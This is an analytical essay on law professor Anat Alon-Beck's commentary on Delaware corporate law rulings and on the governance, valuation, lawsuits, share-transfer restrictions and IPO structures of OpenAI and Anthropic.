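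In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate disputes, invalidated much of the agreement. The court held that the company could have put many of these limits in its charter but could not impose them by private contract. The distinction matters to other shareholders because they vote on charter amendments but usually not on contracts.

The ruling cast doubt on similar agreements at many other companies, and the legislature was soon considering a bill to reverse it. That June, Alon-Beck and Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published *Does the Moelis Decision Warrant a Quick Legislative Fix?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The Delaware Supreme Court had not yet heard an appeal, which was a good reason to wait, but companies and investors wanted to know whether contracts they had relied on for years were still valid.

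Since August 2024, Delaware law has allowed companies to make such contracts with shareholders without amending their charters, though directors still owe fiduciary duties when they sign one. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling because the pension fund that brought the case had sued too late. Both the 2024 law and the reversal favored founders, but the law is what settles whether companies can make these contracts.

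Musk's pay raised the related question of when a founder or chief executive controls a company without owning most of it. In 2018 Tesla's board granted Musk, who owned about 22 percent of the shares, stock options worth up to $55.8 billion if the company met a series of targets. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued, and in January 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Musk had controlled the transaction. As Lagoumis (2026) explains, the defendants then had to prove that both the process and the price were entirely fair. They failed, and the court cancelled the package. In December 2024 the court refused to reinstate the package, even though shareholders had voted for it again.

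Alon-Beck defended the December decision, telling Yahoo Finance that it "reinforces procedural compliance", according to The Daily's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck emphasizes importance of adhering to Delaware law*. She argued that even a famous chief executive has to follow Delaware's rules. Critics of the Chancery rulings replied that Tesla's shareholders had approved the package twice and had made a lot of money under it.

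By March 2025, Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas and other companies were threatening to leave Delaware. That month Delaware passed SB21, which made it harder to challenge deals with powerful shareholders. A shareholder without a majority now counts as a controller only if they have at least a third of the votes and real managerial power. Approval by either independent directors or the other shareholders now protects most deals with a controller, whereas the courts had required both.

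Packin and Alon-Beck think the new definition could make observer seats either more or less attractive to investors. Investors can take an observer seat with less fear that a court will call them controllers. But an ordinary board seat has also become safer, which gives them less reason to settle for observing. They do not predict which effect will be larger.

In November 2025, Alon-Beck and Sophia Fisher asked on the CLS Blue Sky Blog whether courts or the legislature would ultimately shape Delaware's corporate law. The Delaware Supreme Court was then considering a constitutional challenge to SB21. The challengers said the law took away the Court of Chancery's traditional power to review unfair deals. The Supreme Court upheld SB21 in early 2026.

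In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package. It held that cancelling the package was the wrong remedy because Musk had already done the work and would have gone unpaid for it, and it awarded Tesla one dollar in damages. Alon-Beck had covered the October hearing with Fisher and John Livingstone. In January 2026 she wrote that the case had attracted "more Twitter commentary than any fiduciary duty case deserves" and that the saga was over, "at least formally". The court did not decide whether Musk had controlled Tesla in 2018, and under SB21 a shareholder with 22 percent of the votes would no longer count as a controller.

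## How she came to write about OpenAI and Anthropic

Alon-Beck's early writing on AI was about how corporate boards might use it and did not discuss OpenAI or Anthropic. In February 2021 she interviewed Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci, then a law lecturer at Monash University in Australia, for her *Forbes* column. SwissCognitive (2021) and The Wealth Advisor republished the piece as *Artificial Intelligence In The Corporate Boardroom*. She wrote that she wanted to work out how technology companies like Google should use AI in their decisions, and that she and Gramitto Ricci had been friends since her doctoral years at Cornell. Google was in the news because Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI there, had left in a dispute over her research. Alon-Beck's comments in the piece seem to be the closest she has come to explaining publicly why she took up AI, but they explain only that interview,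 not her later work on AI companies.

Most of the column's argument comes from Gramitto Ricci. He warned that directors who consult an AI system may be afraid to disagree with it, even though they, unlike the system, would have to answer for the decision. Delaware requires directors to be human, so an AI system could not take a board seat there. Alon-Beck asked whether compulsory insurance could cover the damage from a system's bad decisions. He replied that insurance pays for harm afterwards, whereas accountability should also prevent it. That answer is somewhat incomplete, since an insurer can charge careless boards more in advance. Alon-Beck closed by calling for more transparency about how the boards of large technology companies make decisions on AI ethics.

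### Altman's firing and return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he had his job back within five days. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise venture capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control. The board's job was to see that OpenAI developed AI safely, not to represent shareholders, as MacLellan (2023) explains in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats, so the other four directors could outvote them. Those four said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The reasons for the firing are still disputed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

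The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but few allies. Microsoft offered him a job within days, hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign, and venture firms pushed for his return. Alon-Beck had written about the power of technology workers in 2020. OpenAI's employees had unusually strong bargaining power because they could quit and leave the company with almost no staff. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI had planned before the firing to hold a sale of employees' shares that would value the company at $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

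Alon-Beck commented on the firing in the press, though she seems not to have written a column about it. While the share sale was pending, she told the *Financial Times* that the episode had hurt OpenAI's valuation and was "just a mess", in a story that Today in the Markets republished as *Share sale set to test financial impact of OpenAI's leadership turmoil*. She doubted that the valuation would rise unless the company took "the proper measures", which she did not specify. She called it "not good" that Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had fired Altman, stayed on the new board. She also discussed the affair with Yahoo Finance, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck examines OpenAI drama* (2023).

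Her pessimism about the price looks misplaced in hindsight, because a funding round in October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Her prediction is hard to test, though, because it was conditional and OpenAI did replace most of its board and hold an independent review. Vinod Khosla came closer when he said that week that the company was "the same or better off", although as an early investor he had a financial interest in its value. There was also a case for keeping D'Angelo. The departing directors had secured an investigation and an assurance that Altman would not rejoin the board, and an entirely new board might have felt less bound by either. Altman rejoined the board anyway in March 2024.

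Microsoft gained a board observer's seat after the crisis. BNN Bloomberg (2024) identified the observer as Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president. Alon-Beck wrote about this part of the story in her work with Packin on board observers. The seat might not have protected Microsoft from another surprise. The directors had reportedly fired Altman on a video call without Brockman, the chair, so they could presumably have left out an observer too.

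Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. It wrote that the new board had made "significant progress" and that it no longer needed the role (Fortune, 2024). Regulators in Europe and the United States had raised concerns about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Apple had been due to take a similar seat, but OpenAI said it would no longer have any observers.

### Valuing OpenAI and suing it

By October 2024 OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation and had to settle how much of the new company Microsoft and the nonprofit should own. Alon-Beck told Yahoo Finance that any valuation should be a range, because outsiders could not fully see OpenAI's models or how it made decisions and might easily pay too much or too little. Angela Lee, a professor at Columbia Business School, added that there are six to ten ways to value a company and that the results could differ by a factor of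 three to five. EMEA Tribune republished the Yahoo Finance story as *The hurdle to turning OpenAI into a for-profit company*.

A valuation can honestly be given as a range, but a charity that gives up an asset has to accept a particular price. If one method values OpenAI at $60 billion and another at $180 billion, a nonprofit that deserves a quarter should get either $15 billion or $45 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), pointed out in the same story that underpaying the nonprofit could lead to a lawsuit, for instance by a state attorney general.

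Payment in shares avoids part of this problem. In the October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Becomes a For-Profit Company*. Microsoft received 27 percent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The value of each stake rises and falls with the company's, so the parties could argue about percentages without first agreeing on what the company was worth in dollars.

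Jill Horwitz, a UCLA law professor who specialises in nonprofit law, told Fortune (2024) that when a charity and a for-profit partner come into conflict, the charitable purpose must always win. The board has to enforce this first, then regulators and the courts. On her view, existing law already settled which side should win a conflict inside OpenAI. Alon-Beck's reported comments focused more on gaps in the law. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discussed Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI* (2025) links her remarks to a need for clearer rules for organisations that combine profit and public purpose.

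Both can be right, because Horwitz's rule is clear for a charity, but the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the mission against profit. Moving OpenAI's business into one made the answer less certain. Chan Loui also argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that money could hardly compensate the nonprofit for losing its inside position at an AI developer. The 2025 deal partly met that objection by giving the Foundation the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. The Foundation's board can therefore still get OpenAI's chief executive removed, if it is willing to replace directors who refuse.

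Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in California in early 2024. He claimed they had broken a founding agreement by putting profit ahead of the public good. Alon-Beck told VentureBeat that Musk had a right to sue but that, as the founder of a competitor, xAI, he had "incentives to sabotage" OpenAI. She expected any judge to see through this motive. Musk dropped the suit and brought a second one, which OpenAI asked the court to dismiss, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*. Alon-Beck commented again on his competing interest in January 2025, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Elon Musk's motives for opposition to OpenAI* (2025).

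Musk's motive matters less than she implied. A competitor can have a valid claim, and a court that doubted his sincerity would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised him. James Denaro, a lawyer VentureBeat also interviewed, questioned the claim itself. He suspected that the "Founding Agreement" was only a general understanding, too vague for a court to enforce. But he thought Musk had a strong policy argument, because otherwise a startup could collect donations as a nonprofit and then move the technology they paid for into a business.

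Alon-Beck also said the case belonged in Delaware, where OpenAI's founders had set up its legal entities. She suggested that Musk had sued in California because he disliked Delaware's rulings against him. A Delaware court had cancelled his Tesla pay only a month earlier. Delaware law would normally govern the duties of OpenAI's directors, but a California court can apply Delaware law, and Musk's claims about promises to him did not depend on where OpenAI was incorporated. He filed his second suit in federal court in California, and it went to trial in the spring of 2026.

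Her reported comments on the trial were more even-handed. She told *The Dispatch* that Musk alleged a breach of trust and wanted damages and new leadership, while OpenAI replied that he had sought control himself (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses Elon Musk's trial against OpenAI*, 2026). In June she talked on the radio about how the case might affect AI regulation and corporate responsibility (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Anat Alon-Beck discusses OpenAI trial*, 2026). Neither university summary includes a verdict or her view of who should have won.

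### The May 2026 post on SPVs

That spring, investors were eager to buy shares in AI companies but could rarely do so directly. One market participant told Fortune (2026) that there might be as much as $1 trillion in demand for $30 billion to $50 billion of available Anthropic shares. Many buyers turned to SPVs, and in May Alon-Beck wrote a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about what they had actually bought.

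She began with two announcements that she dated to 11 May. OpenAI had warned that transfers of its shares without its consent might be invalid. The warning covered special purpose vehicles (SPVs), "tokenized interests" (digital tokens tied to shares) and forward contracts, in which a seller promises to deliver shares later. Anthropic had declared that any transfer its board had not approved was "void". Alon-Beck read the announcements as the start of a "pre-IPO cleanup".

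She argued that the companies' incentives changed as they moved from raising money to preparing for an IPO. While they were raising money, SPVs let people around the world invest in them indirectly and kept the official number of shareholders low enough to avoid public reporting under Section 12(g). She wrote that the companies, venture funds, lawyers and regulators all knew this, and nobody objected because it was useful. But a company preparing for an IPO needs to know who owns its shares and wants to avoid lawsuits over them. So the companies began to disown arrangements they had tolerated or even encouraged, and the investors may find that they own nothing enforceable. This is what she meant by opacity as a growth strategy. She ended by asking who owns what, who bears the loss, and whether "trillion-dollar private companies" should stay outside the disclosure rules that apply to other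 large companies.

Her account of the timing is wrong. OpenAI's *Unauthorized OpenAI Equity Transactions* (2025) is dated 16 July 2025, ten months before her post. Anthropic first published its notice, *Unauthorized Anthropic stock sales and investment scams* (2026), on 11 February. The news in May was that Anthropic had expanded the warning and named eight firms, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026). Both notices use the word "void", so Anthropic went no further than OpenAI in that respect. It was stricter in refusing to let any SPV acquire its stock, whereas OpenAI acknowledged that not every offer was a problem.

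Anthropic's stated reason was to protect people from invalid transfers and fraud, including fake share certificates. OpenAI said that some sellers might be trying to evade its restrictions, and that unauthorised transfers could break securities law and leave both buyers and sellers liable. Neither company mentioned an IPO or a shareholder count. These reasons do not refute hers, because a company can want both to stop fraud and to tidy up its list of shareholders.

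Her more serious charge is that the companies used SPVs to grow, but she gives little direct evidence for it in the post. She doesn't estimate how many people had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic through SPVs, or cite a case in which either company encouraged one. Much of the trade was also in existing shares, where the buyer's money goes to an earlier shareholder and the company gains only indirectly, for example because employees can cash out and a high resale price helps in the next funding round.

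The newsletter OnlyCFO describes an episode that partly supports her. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, it sold $1.3 billion of Anthropic stock, mostly to SPVs that Anthropic's board had apparently approved. Many of these SPVs then sold interests to families and small investors. If that is right, Anthropic had accepted SPVs before it announced that it did not permit them. But the money went to FTX's bankruptcy estate, so the sale is better evidence that Anthropic tolerated SPVs than that it used them to grow.

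If an approved SPV sells units to 50 families, Anthropic's books still list only the SPV as a shareholder. Anthropic's notice treats an unapproved sale of any interest in its stock as void, so the families would probably have to pursue the SPV's manager for their money. They may never need to, though. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) argues that such restrictions are common at startups and that Anthropic was unlikely to do much enforcement, since that could delay its IPO. A company can hardly police private contracts in which the registered holder keeps the shares and promises someone else the gains. Under Delaware law, a restriction added after people buy their shares binds them only if they agree to it.

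The warning still hurt some investors. Publicly traded funds that advertised exposure to Anthropic fell sharply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally*. The trading platform Hiive, one of the eight firms, objected that it never handled transfers without the company's approval. Within weeks, Anthropic had cut the list to four. A later version names only Unicorns Exchange, though Anthropic adds that removing a firm does not mean it approves the firm's investments.

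OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to the trillion-dollar value in Alon-Beck's question. OpenAI reported a valuation of $852 billion in March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic reached $965 billion at the end of May. But Section 12(g) depends on the number of shareholders, so a company worth $1 trillion with 300 holders of record can stay private. The notices could help a company stay private, because one that has publicly banned SPVs can say it did not know that investors were using them to evade the rule. Alon-Beck does not make this point, but it fits her suspicion that the companies benefit from not knowing their investors.

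### Who decides at Anthropic

In July 2026 Alon-Beck turned from Anthropic's shareholders to its directors. She told *Inc.* that the central question about its governance was who has the legal authority and accountability to resolve conflicts between its public mission and shareholders' profits, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Anat Alon-Beck comments on Anthropic's new ad* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the two, but Delaware's statute does not specify which takes priority.

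Anthropic answered part of her question in its October IPO filing. An independent trust, set up to protect the company's mission, appoints a majority of the directors, while the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker. The public could buy shares from 19 November, but Anthropic warned in the filing that shareholders might find it hard to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

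If Anthropic had to choose between releasing a profitable model and holding it back as unsafe, the board would therefore make the final legal decision, and the trust chooses most of the board. It is less clear who could hold the directors accountable. Shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how the directors balance profit and mission if together they own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. That is a small stake in a company of Anthropic's size. But Delaware law largely shields the directors, and the members of the public the mission is meant to benefit cannot sue. ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), concluded that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its promise.

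Other commentators worried whether these powers would work under pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote that the mission "needs machinery" (*Berkeley Law professor*, 2026). Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI startups. It would at least make particular directors responsible for raising objections, though the full board could presumably still overrule them.

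OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority in November 2023, but it did not protect them once the staff and investors sided with Altman. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem if its directors overruled the founders. Employees who hold shares would see the share price fall the same day a model was delayed, and they could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Alon-Beck's July question was about legal authority, not this kind of pressure, which is closer to her earlier work on employees.
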